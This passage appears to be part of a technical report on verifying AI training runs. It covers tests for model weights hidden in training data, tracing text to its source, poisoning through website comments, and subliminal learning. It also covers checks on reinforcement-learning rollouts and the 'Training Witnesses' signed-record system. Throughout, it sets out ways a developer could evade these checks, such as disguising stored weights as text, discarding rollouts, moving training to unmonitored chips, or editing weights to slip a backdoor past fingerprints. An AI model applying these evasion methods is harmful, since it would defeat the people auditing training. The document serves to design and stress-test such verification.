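Raw weights stored as text would probably stand out in such a test, but a large anomaly can change what counts as normal. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English collection, nearly all of it landed among the outliers. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20%, it was no more likely to be an outlier than a random document. In the illustration, one checkpoint should stand out, but 18 checkpoints with Adam's averages might not.

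The verifier can avoid this by taking its expected token frequencies from outside the dataset. It would then more often flag honest but unusual data, such as technical papers, rare languages and new kinds of synthetic text. A developer could still disguise stored results as text with ordinary token frequencies.

### Tracing text to its source

The second method is data tracing, in which the developer shows where a random sample of its data came from. A verifier can check synthetic text by regenerating it, so text supposedly taken from the web is harder to verify.

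Searching a web-sized collection is now practical. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of 46 TB of text in about 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual processors. At that rate, indexing 4 TB would take four or five days. In their tests, counting exact matches for a 1,000-byte passage took up to 25 seconds, so a verifier could look up one such passage from each of 1,000 documents in about seven hours.

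Exact searches miss text that has changed even slightly. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to prevent a match. It also warns that a broken search returns nothing, which looks the same as the text being absent. Honest developers clean and reformat the text they collect, so a verifier who relied on exact matches would raise many false alarms.

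*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) matches texts despite small edits by hashing short sequences of words and searching for documents in which many of the same hashes appear in the same order with similar spacing. They tested it on a collection of 171 million web pages, using 1,000 edited texts that shared about half a page with a document in the collection and 1,000 that resembled a document but shared at most a sentence or two. It found 99% of the true matches with practically no false ones. At the same detection rate, about half the matches from a standard method for finding near-duplicates were false.

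Olsen and colleagues did not design the program for thoroughly paraphrased or translated text. Their test also counted a match when only one passage of a longer text came from the collection. A verifier looking for stored results would need to check how much of each document the match covers, since a document could contain half a page of genuine text alongside stored results.

A correct match is still no guarantee if someone has compromised the source. Baker and colleagues note that the creator of a public dataset could hide a message in it, and so could anyone whose website the dataset includes. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in website comments would reach a training dataset. They found comment sections on 3.4% of web pages. In their simulation, text extraction preserved 72%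 of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the affected pages then passed the filters for language and quality:

- 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13% of documents

This is enough to poison a model but not to store a checkpoint. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 225 bytes. If the 4 TB dataset contained a billion documents, comments in 0.13% of them would hold about 0.3 GB, less than 2% of the 20 GB checkpoint. A developer that secretly controlled whole websites, or worked with a dataset's creator, could store far more.

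A verifier could accept only public datasets so old that a developer would have had to prepare the deception impractically far in advance. Baker and colleagues concede that this would make models worse, presumably because developers could not use recent material. For text from private suppliers, they suggest relying on whistleblowers if enough people are involved. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record each web document's address and date and every later change to it. A verifier could then repeat the cleaning and check whether it produces the text in the training record.

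### A reference model's accuracy

The verifier can also measure how well an existing language model predicts the data. High accuracy suggests that the data resemble the model's training text, while stored weights would be almost impossible to predict. Seo and colleagues compared their frequency test with a filter of this kind, using a 137-million-parameter model. Running a model of that size over a trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than half a percent of the computation for training the 10-billion-parameter model. The verifier could therefore check the whole dataset instead of a sample.

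This method's results overlap only partly with those of the frequency test. When each flagged the most unusual tenth of the documents, only about half of those flagged by the model were also outliers in average token frequency. The model was better at finding text that looked like proper sentences but made no sense. But Seo and colleagues note that language models often misclassify repetitive or patterned noise as valid text.

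Repetitive text can hide little data, because predictable text carries little information. Ordinary prose can hide much more, since it contains very roughly one bit per character that even a good model cannot predict. Across 4 TB, that adds up to around 500 GB, 25 times the size of the checkpoint. In principle, a developer could therefore store weights in fluent text without causing an unusual accuracy score, although the weights would have to be disguised very well.

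The method can also flag useful data. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on data filtered this way scored 7.9 on a set of maths and logic tests, while a model trained on unfiltered data scored 13.2. They suspect that the filter removed small but valuable amounts of maths and programming text. A verifier who treated low accuracy as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse developers with unusual specialities.

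### Reading by an AI model

In Baker and colleagues' fourth method, a capable AI model reads the data and checks whether they look as expected. It might detect long strings of characters with no apparent purpose, or a supposed maths lesson whose numbers have nothing to do with the problem. If the inspecting model had a trillion parameters, reading 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of the computation for the example training run. Reading the entire dataset would take 33 times as much computation as the training run. This method is therefore best for random samples and for documents that the simpler tests have flagged.

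An AI reader can miss a signal that has no visible meaning. Researchers have found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's preferences from apparently unrelated text if both started from the same base model, an effect called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with paraphrases that had passed strict checks for faithfulness to the originals. Training on them still raised students' preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points, and by 18 points when the content contradicted that preference. The paper suggests that tracking which model wrote the data, and testing that model directly, may work better than filtering the text.

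Two other studies looked for the signal in the data's effect on a model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, steered a teacher toward a preference and found that gradients computed on its text were correlated with the steering direction. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, trained copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for the most consistent change to the weights across the datasets. When they amplified this change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. This revealed the preference without the method having any information about it.

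Egan and colleagues' method always returns some direction, whether or not the data contain a hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. The method also requires several varied datasets from one teacher. More importantly, a preference is a tiny amount of information compared with a checkpoint, and the students acquired it through genuine training. These experiments show that a verifier can't conclude a dataset contains nothing hidden just because an AI reader finds nothing suspicious in it, but they don't show that an AI reader would overlook 20 GB of stored weights.

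A verifier could test its AI model by mixing documents known to contain stored weights into its sample and counting how many the model recognises. This would supply the recognition rate that the illustration had to assume. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for filters, which uses planted malicious samples. Developers could prepare for the verifier's test if they obtained the inspecting model, so Baker and colleagues suggest protecting that model's weights too, for instance on a trusted cluster. They also suggest storing the inspected programs securely for later analysis. This might deter a developer from relying on a disguise that works today, because a better test could expose it years later.

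## Reinforcement learning data produced during the run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the scored attempts. The updated model then makes the next attempts. Most of the training data therefore don't exist when the run starts. Choi and colleagues say their 2023 protocol "does not apply to online or reinforcement learning".

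The random seed made from the whole dataset fails in reinforcement learning. It stops a developer from crafting data to steer the weights only because the developer can't predict those weights, and here the developer always has the current weights, since it needs them to generate the next batch. Segment retraining still works if the developer has kept the attempts and their scores, but it repeats only the training. It doesn't show that the model wrote the attempts, and generating them usually takes up most of the chips' time.

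### Generation, scoring and updates

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of a run into four phases. The model generates attempts, called rollouts, the developer's software scores them, the training code updates the weights, and the system copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts. Scoring an answer to a maths problem may only require comparing it with a known answer, while other tasks need software tests, a second model or a person.

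In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and the training code compares each score with the rest of the group:

- advantage of an attempt = (its score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though generating it took as much computation as any other group.

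Generation is usually the longest phase. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per round, and their own measurements were 49% for a workload with fairly short answers and 58% for one with long reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found an average of 64% for a seven-billion-parameter model. The share can also change within a project. For the larger of the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 23% of the time and updates took 41% in the short first stage, but generation took 87% in a later stage with longer answers. Scoring took about 11 seconds in total over the first 150 rounds. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) reports that recent large runs used 80 to 84% of their chips for generation, including one that used 4,096 of 4,864.

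These are shares of time or chips, and generation's share of the operations can be much lower. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if a run trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. Generation takes longer because a model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. Karvonen and colleagues note that models often process finished text three to five times faster than they write it. Generation therefore matters less for a legal threshold in FLOP than for compute accounting, where the use of chip time has to be explained.

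Some reported figures mix the two measures. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on attempts generated by volunteers' machines around the world, and reports 4.5 times as many FLOP for generation as for training. By the rules of thumb, the machines would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for every token used in training, so the figure may partly reflect how much computation the chips could have done.

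### An example with 16 attempts per task

Suppose a model with 10¹⁰ parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million tasks, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Generating all the attempts takes 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The developer trains only on the best attempt at each task, which takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and lists only those attempts in the training record. A verifier who knew that the model had written the listed attempts would add 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generating them and estimate a total of 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The true total is 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost five times as much.

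The next table shows how the gap depends on what the developer keeps.

| Attempts used for training | True total, FLOP | Total calculated from the kept attempts, FLOP | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.28 × 10²² | 1.28 × 10²² | 0% |
| All 16, but for only half the tasks | 8.0 × 10²¹ | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 20% |
| Best 4 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 43% |
| Best 1 | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 79% |

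Honest developers also discard attempts. In GRPO, a group of attempts that all get the same score provides no reward signal, so developers may discard it. A developer who did this would be in the second row of the table if half the groups had identical scores. Jaghouar and colleagues kept generating attempts until they had a full batch of groups that each contained differing scores.

The missing attempts also leave chip time unexplained. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation time is roughly proportional to the number of attempts, so in the last row the record would account for only about a sixteenth of generation time. A verifier couldn't tell whether the rest was spent on discarded attempts or on something else.

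### Committing to each batch

Choi and colleagues outline an extension of their method for developers who receive data in instalments. The developer makes a new seed from each instalment and uses it to shuffle that instalment before training. They require each instalment to be large enough that the developer can't try different orders until it finds one that suits it.

The difficulty in reinforcement learning is that a single update averages over all its examples, so their order makes no difference, even though 512 groups can be arranged in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways. Fanucci and El Hassani made one update from each batch of 512 groups, so shuffling the batch would have changed nothing. Jaghouar and colleagues made eight updates from each batch of 4,096 attempts, so shuffling would have affected which attempts went into each update.

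Committing to a hash of each batch still prevents the developer from replacing the batch later, but a hash doesn't show where the attempts came from. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) adds that even an exact replay of a reinforcement learning record doesn't establish that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

Baker and colleagues suggest using a verifier-supplied number to guard against precomputed results, and this would help here too. If the seed for generating attempts depends on the number, the developer can't have generated the attempts before receiving it. If the developer also has to share results frequently, it can't have generated them much later either. A verifier could combine these measures by issuing a new number after the developer commits to each checkpoint and requiring a commitment to the next batch soon afterwards. This would leave the developer little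 time to craft a batch that steers the weights. Baker and colleagues also suggest inspecting the data for signs of such crafting.

The developer would have to keep much more data than usual. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that developers typically discard attempts after the update that uses them. The text is easy to store, since all 16 million attempts in the example would take up about 640 GB at four bytes per token. The weights are harder to store because the verifier needs the version that generated each attempt. One copy of the INTELLECT-2 weights takes up 62 GB, so saving a copy for each of a thousand rounds would take 62 TB.

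*SciCheck* describes a way to save storage space, though it wasn't designed for reinforcement learning. The developer commits to a stretch of checkpoints, and a random number generated after the commitment determines which ones will be checked. The developer keeps those and deletes the rest. A developer could also save fewer checkpoints and recreate the ones in between by repeating the updates.

### Fixing the tasks and seeds

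A developer who can choose which attempts to report might generate 100 and present the best 16 as the whole group. Fixing the tasks and random seeds in advance would prevent this. In INTELLECT-2, a formula assigned tasks to each volunteer's machine based on its address, the current step and how many batches it had already submitted. Volunteers therefore couldn't pick easy tasks or reuse finished ones.

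Fanucci and El Hassani fix the randomness too. They run an open network that pays independent operators to generate attempts. For each checkpoint, a coordinator picks a secret number and immediately publishes its hash. The random numbers used to choose each token depend on this secret, the task, the checkpoint, the attempt's place in the group and the token's position, but not on the operator. An operator who dislikes an attempt can't redraw it and can only give up the whole group and the payment for it.

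If a regulator adopted this scheme, the verifier would act as the coordinator and the developer as the operators. The developer could generate extra attempts in secret, but couldn't present them as part of the declared group. An operator could still, in principle, choose early tokens with later random numbers in mind, because it receives the numbers for the whole attempt at the start. Releasing the numbers one token at a time would prevent this, but would conflict with letting operators work independently, which the network depends on.

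### Rerunning a sample of attempts

The verifier can test whether the declared checkpoint generated an attempt in the same way as for synthetic data made before a run, by counting how often the checkpoint and seed produce the same token. But during reinforcement learning, the weights change with every update, and large runs often generate attempts with slightly old weights so that chips don't have to wait for new ones. Jaghouar and colleagues used weights from at least two steps earlier. Fanucci and El Hassani accepted attempts from up to 16 checkpoints back, with an average of 2.3. The training record therefore has to list the checkpoint that generated each attempt.

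Fanucci and El Hassani measured match rates for a nine-billion-parameter model. They counted only positions where the model's most likely token had a probability below 99%.

| How the attempt was generated | Tokens that match |
|---|---|
| Declared checkpoint, last layer calculated at 32 bits | 99.4% |
| Declared checkpoint, last layer calculated at 16 bits | 98.6% |
| Declared checkpoint with weights compressed to 8 bits | 96.3–97.0% |
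| Declared checkpoint with weights compressed to 4 bits | about 85.5% |
| Checkpoint from 4 updates earlier | 97.0% |
| Checkpoint from 8 updates earlier | 94.9% |

Hardware had little effect, as honest results from five types of graphics card differed by at most 0.06 percentage points. Compressing the weights to 4 bits, which let one card generate 59% more paid tokens per second, was easy to detect. Compression to 8 bits is harder to identify because it gives about the same match rate as an uncompressed model four updates old. When the checkpoint was known, a single attempt was usually enough to detect 8-bit compression. Given one attempt from an honest model and one from an 8-bit copy, comparing their match rates identified the copy 98 to 99.7% of the time.

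The test barely did better than chance when the model's working memory, but not its weights, was compressed to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues could detect this kind of compression by measuring the size of each mismatch instead of just counting matches, which typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For compute accounting, a small difference in numerical precision matters less than whether the declared generation happened at all.

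Even rerunning the same software on the same card reproduced only about 99.6% of tokens, and only 67 of 128 attempts matched exactly. Exact repetition is possible under stricter control. *EigenAI* reports that every hash matched across 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, though an older type of Nvidia chip gave slightly different scores.

Fanucci and El Hassani also used their test in a live run of 158 updates on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 operator accounts. They required a match rate of at least 90% for each attempt and limited the size of the largest mismatch. A 95% threshold would have kept every honest attempt from the current checkpoint in their tests, but they chose 90% to allow for older weights. Over the first 131 updates, these checks excluded about 1.5% of attempts, some of them probably honest, and rejecting whole groups excluded at most another 1%. The checks also stopped a faulty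 or dishonest operator whose match rates fell as low as 58%. They don't guarantee that the test will detect a forger who stays within the limits.

The test takes very little computation. Drawing tokens with the prescribed random numbers slowed generation by 0.7% at 16 bits. Checking the tokens added almost no computation because training already runs the model over every attempt. A verifier who retrains a segment would also need little extra computation, since the forward pass needed to repeat the updates can also test where the attempts came from. In the example with a million tasks, checking 300 random attempts separately would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the computation used for generation.

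Jaghouar and colleagues used another method, in which each machine saves a compressed summary of the model's internal calculations. This slowed generation by about 1%, and checking an attempt could be 100 times faster than generating it. Because such a summary can't show that the model wrote the text, they also looked at the probability the model assigned to each token. If a smaller model had written the text, unusually many tokens would have had probabilities close to zero.

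Small software details can make honest work fail these tests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes programs that skip the random draw when only one token is available. If the verifier's program draws anyway, the two sequences of random numbers no longer match. Fanucci and El Hassani's first version had a similar problem, because a counter reset whenever the software paused an attempt in order to free memory. This penalised honest operators with smaller cards. They also turned off speculative decoding.

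### Recording discarded attempts

The developer would need to commit to every attempt before deciding which ones to train on, so that it couldn't later leave out the ones it rejected. But if discarded attempts earn credit, the developer could invent some. Discarded attempts never affect the weights, so segment retraining can't expose a false one, and the verifier has to sample them separately. Fanucci and El Hassani sample 15% of the groups that they don't train on.

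Prescribed seeds make inventing attempts much harder, because the text has to match what the model would have written. A developer could still save time by generating that text more efficiently than it declared. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could declare workloads whose outputs it can predict with less computation than running the model. They suggest that the verifier also check the model's intermediate calculations. The verifier could limit the time gained through faster software by assuming that generation was efficient when calculating how many chip-hours the attempts account for.

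Tasks that involve tools are harder to repeat. When a model browses a website or runs commands, the responses become part of the text it continues from, and a website may respond differently next time. The verifier can accept the recorded responses and check only the model's tokens, but this leaves the responses and the score unchecked. Repeating the whole task requires a copy of the environment that always starts in the same state. Fanucci and El Hassani converted a collection of 14,601 command-line tasks to run offline and kept 4,998 whose scoring passed tests.

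### Data that leave the monitored site

Generation and training can happen in different places. In INTELLECT-2, volunteers generated the attempts and a central cluster did the training. An inspector who counted only the central cluster's operations would have found about 18% of the total, by Jaghouar and colleagues' figures. A complete record of the attempts would show the missing operations, but not whose chips performed them. About 77% of the training tokens in the first 131 updates of Fanucci and El Hassani's run came from operators who hadn't declared their hardware.

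The reverse case is more worrying for a verifier. If monitored chips generate the attempts and unmonitored chips train on them, the monitored site's record contains no training. In the example where the developer keeps one attempt in 16, generation accounts for 84% of the operations, so most of the computation behind the new model could happen on the monitored chips. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* adds to this concern, since it finds that the improvement a run produces can be recovered from the data the run generates.

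*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an article from early 2026, estimates that a developer might train about as efficiently as before if it used 95% of its computation to generate attempts on monitored chips and 5% to calculate updates in secret data centres. The large runs described above used 16 to 20% of their chips for updates. With only 5%, the developer could train on roughly a quarter as many attempts. According to the article, this might not matter much because the model learns little from most attempts.

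Such a developer would have to get the attempts out of the monitored site and new weights into it, and a verifier can restrict both. The article proposes three measures and expects any one of them to make this kind of training impractical with current algorithms:

- showing that declared work explains more than 95% of the monitored chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new weights can't build up there
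- rerunning outputs accurately enough that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could be something other than what the developer declared

Prototypes at the time left about 1% of the outgoing data unexplained. The article considers this too loose, but it also cites evidence that training starts to suffer when a developer keeps only one attempt in 16. A 1% limit would force the developer to keep no more than about one in 100, so even that limit might slow training somewhat. A limit of 0.01% would mean keeping at most about one in 10,000, a far smaller share than in any published run the author had seen. In a later note, the author became more optimistic and thought accurate reruns and checks on memory were probably workable at short notice.

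*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record everything entering and leaving a data centre, so that a separate cluster could rerun a sample. According to the paper, this would prevent the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but wouldn't directly prevent the work itself.

These limits don't help when the outgoing text is exactly what the developer declared. A developer might generate a dataset with an approved model and send it to another site for training. The rerun would match, and the verifier would have to find out where the data went. If the second site is also declared, its training record should contain the same hashes, and the verifier can add the two sites' computation. If the second site is secret, the first site's records can show how much data left, but not how much training was done on it.

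## Training Witnesses, a 2026 system for signed training records

A developer can't commit in advance to data that a run hasn't produced yet. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that instead builds the training record during the run, with one signed entry for every weight update. A verifier can check the finished record on a single processor core without repeating any training.

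Liu and Sharma built the system to help check scientific research. They cite 60,000 submissions to one machine learning conference this year, far more than anyone can check. A paper's results may also depend on something it doesn't mention, such as training on the test questions. Repeating a large training run takes too much computation for a reviewer, so Liu and Sharma want the researcher to supply the evidence. Their website receives records while the models train, checks them and lists the verified runs. It also names any known text collections it recognises in the data.

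This purpose doesn't require measuring computation. The system doesn't try to establish whose chips ran the training, how long they took or who wrote the training text. It assumes an opponent who controls the training code, data, memory and storage, but a researcher who wants a better score will usually spend much less on defeating the system than a government would to evade a treaty.

### One entry per update

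The record starts with a root entry. This contains a number that the developer can use for only one run, the time, and hashes of the starting weights and the training code. A second entry contains hashes of the recording software itself. Every update then adds an entry in these steps:

1. The software records a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser state (such as Adam's running averages) and hashes of the batch.
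2. The developer's code performs the update, and the software records the same information about the new weights and optimiser state.
3. A random number, which depends on everything recorded so far, determines whether the software replays the update. It replayed 1% of updates in the main tests.
4. For a replay, the software restores the earlier state, runs the declared code on the same batch and compares the results. It checks the fingerprint of the weights and the whole optimiser state, and also records one randomly chosen weight from each version.
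5. If the developer saves a checkpoint, the software records a hash of the whole file and the values of a few random weights.

The developer has to submit the result of an update before learning whether the software will replay it, so it can't cheat only on the updates that won't be replayed. The random choice of which updates to replay depends on secrets held by a program on the developer's own machine. In *SciCheck*, the random choice can instead come from the next block of a public ledger, which nobody can know in advance.

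Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone altered an old entry, it would no longer match the hash in the next. The software signs each entry with a key that it uses once, then derives the next key from it by a one-way calculation. Someone who obtains the current key therefore can't work out earlier keys and use them to rewrite earlier entries.

Replaying an update on the same chips moments later avoids most rounding problems. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where one machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different types of machine give results identical to the last bit. Replays in Training Witnesses need only determinism, which most training software offers as a setting. In a small test, Liu and Sharma's system left the training loss unchanged to the last bit.

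The declared code is a compiled program exported from JAX or PyTorch, two common libraries for training. It receives only the weights, the optimiser state and the batch, so it can't fetch more data. The software measures the program's size, because a very large program could contain its own training data.

### A fingerprint that runs at every update

Donaghy and colleagues hashed all of OPEN-1B's weights at every update, which added about six seconds to each step. On six machines, hashing slowed their system from 217,400 tokens a second to 169,400, though they expect to remove most of the delay by hashing on the chips themselves.

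Liu and Sharma hash a much smaller summary. They treat each row of a weight matrix as a list of numbers, multiply it by a set of fixed random directions, and hash the results:

- summary of a row = (row · q₁, row · q₂, …, row · qₗ)

Each dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The directions q₁ to qₗ are perpendicular and have length one. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes using random projections similarly to compress a model's internal calculations when checking generated text. That version could use just two output tokens to detect a model compressed to 4 bits.

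For example, if a row has four weights and the single direction is (½, ½, ½, ½), the summary is half the sum of the weights. Any change to a single weight changes the summary, so raising one weight by 0.1 raises the summary by 0.05. A change can go unnoticed only if it alters at least two weights, such as by raising one by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1, which leaves the summary the same.

With more directions, the changes must cancel out in all of them at once. Liu and Sharma prove that, for random directions, a hidden change to a row must alter more weights than there are directions. If a row has 2,048 weights and the number of directions is 1% of that, rounded up to 21, a hidden change must alter at least 22 weights, by amounts that satisfy 21 equations. The replay also records one random weight, because the more weights a hidden change alters, the more likely the sampled weight is to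 reveal it.

### Completeness and soundness

The completeness theorem guarantees that the verifier always accepts a record if every recorded update follows from the declared code and the released model is one of the recorded checkpoints. The guarantee assumes that replays are exact, so an honest developer could still fail verification if their software gave slightly different results each time.

The soundness theorem limits the chance that the verifier accepts a record with at least k false updates, and this limit shrinks as k grows. It also guarantees a negligible chance of acceptance if all the updates are correct but the released model isn't among the recorded checkpoints, so a developer who trains one model under supervision and releases another is very unlikely to pass verification.

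If the software replays each update with probability p, and replaying a false update always exposes it, then:

- chance of detecting at least one false update = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Xia and colleagues give the same formula for audits that select each step independently. The table shows its results for a run of 18,000 updates, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, if each false update secretly uses 50% more data.

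| False updates | Extra computation for the whole run | Chance of detection, 1% replayed | Chance of detection, 5% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |

The last row describes the same amount of undeclared data as one altered segment in Choi and colleagues' protocol, where retraining three of the 18 segments gave only a 17% chance of picking the altered one. Sampling single updates is much more effective because the verifier can pick any of the 1,000 false updates, rather than having to pick the one segment that contains them all.

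The formula simplifies Liu and Sharma's actual bound, which allows for changes designed to leave the fingerprint alone:

- chance that one false update goes unnoticed ≤ 1 − p × (fewest weights a hidden change must touch ÷ all weights)

There is also a negligible term for breaking the cryptography. Suppose the model has 100 million weights and the smallest hidden change touches 22 of them. With p at 1%, the guaranteed chance of detecting one such change is about 2 in a billion. For 300 such changes, the guaranteed chance is still less than one in a million, compared with the 95% in the table.

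The table is the better guide for ordinary undeclared data. Extra training changes most of the weights and, with an update rule such as Adam, also the optimiser state. The replay compares the whole optimiser state, so it would expose the false update. The weaker guarantee matters more when someone edits a few weights directly, for instance to insert a backdoor.

Both figures also assume that the developer gets only one attempt. A record with 300 false updates would pass about one time in 20, so a developer who could keep starting again would eventually succeed. Liu and Sharma prevent this by treating an abandoned run as a failed one. This rule would penalize large projects for interruptions, which are normal at that scale. OPEN-1B took 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. A regulator could instead treat an interruption as an ambiguous finding. For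 such findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the developer for clarification and then, if necessary, temporarily increasing the rate of random checks.

### Tests on models of up to two billion parameters

Liu and Sharma added, removed and replaced training sequences without declaring the changes, and replayed 1% of the updates. The system detected the changes almost every time once there were enough to poison a model, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. It also caught added data, which memorisation tests usually miss. But the changes were spread evenly over the run, and if they had all been in one update, the chance of replaying it would have been 1%.

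In another test, the researchers altered different parts of a 100-million-parameter model by varying amounts to see which changes the fingerprint would miss. The few changes it missed had almost no effect on the model's predictions and never changed which tokens the model ranked highest.

A more demanding test assumed that the attacker knew the random directions. The attack started from an honestly trained 100-million-parameter model and used further training to change its output on one set of texts while preserving its output on another. It also removed the part of each change that would affect the fingerprint. The fingerprint still detected the changes in every reported result. These changes would have been undetectable in exact arithmetic, so rounding presumably made them detectable. Computers store weights with limited precision, so the changes' effects on the fingerprint rarely cancel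 out perfectly. The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't cover this effect. Verifiers with different hardware would also have to tolerate some rounding differences, which might let an attacker make small changes undetected.

The system adds moderate overhead. Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two H100 chips took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. Replaying 1% of the updates should account for only about one percentage point of the extra time. Most of the rest probably comes from copying the optimiser state and writing the record, the main sources of overhead in a smaller test. Replaying 5% might therefore add only a few more percentage points, and would reduce the number of false updates needed for a 95% chance of detection from 299 to 59.

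These measurements covered only 100 million training tokens on a model with 2.02 billion parameters, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than a fifth of the computation for Choi and colleagues' much smaller GPT-2 model. The measurements give a fair idea of the overhead per update, but don't show how the system would perform over weeks of training on thousands of chips. If the 19% overhead held at that scale and costs rose in proportion to training time, a $100 million run would cost up to $19 million more. That is still far less than a fivefold slowdown like OPEN-1B's would add.

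### The cost of saving every state

Liu and Sharma compare their system with *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning*, a 2026 paper by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia. By their account, that scheme also replays updates at random, but it saves the full training state so it can return to any update it picks. With Adam, the state is three numbers per weight. At four bytes each, this comes to 1.2 GB for a model with 100 million parameters and 24 GB for one with 2.02 billion, and the chips have to wait while the data move.

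Witnesses avoids most of the waiting. It copies the optimiser state while the chip works on the next calculation, and waits for the copy to finish only if it has to replay the update. It can recover the old weights by subtracting the latest change from the new ones, so it doesn't need a copy of them. On a 100-million-parameter model and a single A100 chip, Liu and Sharma found their system "dramatically faster" at a comparable detection rate, though they don't give a ratio.

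A developer can save more time by copying the state less often and, when necessary, repeating the few updates since the last copy. If r is the share of updates with a copy, the average cost per update is:

- cost = copying cost × r + ½ × replay cost × p × (1/r − 1)

For example, suppose copying the state takes half as long as repeating an update. Copying it after every update would add 50% to the training time. With p at 1%, copying it about every ten updates would add the least time, just under 10%. The best interval depends on how quickly the data centre can move data.

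### Looking up a text in the record

The record contains two kinds of hash for each batch. A secure hash commits the developer to the whole batch. The second kind allows searches. The software slides a window of L tokens along the batch, one token at a time, and calculates a hash at each position:

- hash of a window = t₁ × aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂ × aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L, reduced modulo p

Here t₁ to t_L are the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary, a is a fixed number, and p is now a large prime, not the replay rate. "Modulo p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p.

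To find out whether a model was trained on a text, the verifier hashes the text in the same way and searches the record. A match shows that the text was in a declared batch. If a valid record contains no match, the exact text wasn't in any declared batch. Most methods can provide evidence only that a text was included. With evidence that a text was absent, a researcher could show that a model wasn't trained on the test questions. A regulator could also search the record for forbidden material. But the search finds only exact matches, so it misses edited text, and the verifier can't search for a passage shorter than L tokens.

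The hashes would also help trace text between data centres. If one site generates a dataset and another trains on it, the windows should match even if the second site has shuffled the documents, provided both sites divide text into the same tokens. The verifier can also use the number of windows to estimate how many tokens the run used, which it needs to calculate the training computation.

The search hashes could expose the data they are meant to protect. Neighbouring windows differ by only one token at each end, so:

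- next hash = a × current hash − aᴸ × token that left + token that entered, reduced modulo p

Liu and Sharma's experiments use a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, which gives about 10¹⁰ possible pairs of unknown tokens. If p is much larger than that, normally only one pair fits. If the formula is used as published, anyone who has the hashes in order and knows a, L and p could therefore recover the text. Passing each result through a secure hash would block this calculation, but someone who already knew one passage of L tokens could still extend it by trying every possible next token. A developer with valuable data would want to keep these hashes private and let the verifier search them on a trusted cluster.

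### Hidden computation

Training Witnesses is most useful against undeclared training data. If a developer does extra training between two entries, the weights at the start of the second no longer match those at the end of the first, and the verifier can see this without replaying any training. Extra training within an entry makes the update recorded there false, and the table above gives the chance of detecting it.

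However, the theorem covers the number of false updates, not the amount of computation in each. A single false update could contain a large amount of undeclared training and still have only a 1% chance of being replayed. The record contains only hashes of the weights, so a verifier can't tell from it how far the weights moved. The software could also record the size of each update, as Xia and colleagues' system does, and the verifier could always replay the largest. A verifier who receives the record during the run could also question any entry that took unusually long.

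The system does not cover any earlier training that shaped the starting weights. Liu and Sharma want it to work for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model, so they make no claim about where the starting weights came from. The verifier gets a copy of these weights to inspect, and the root entry contains their hash. For a model supposedly trained from scratch, the verifier could also apply Choi and colleagues' rule and regenerate the starting weights from a declared seed.

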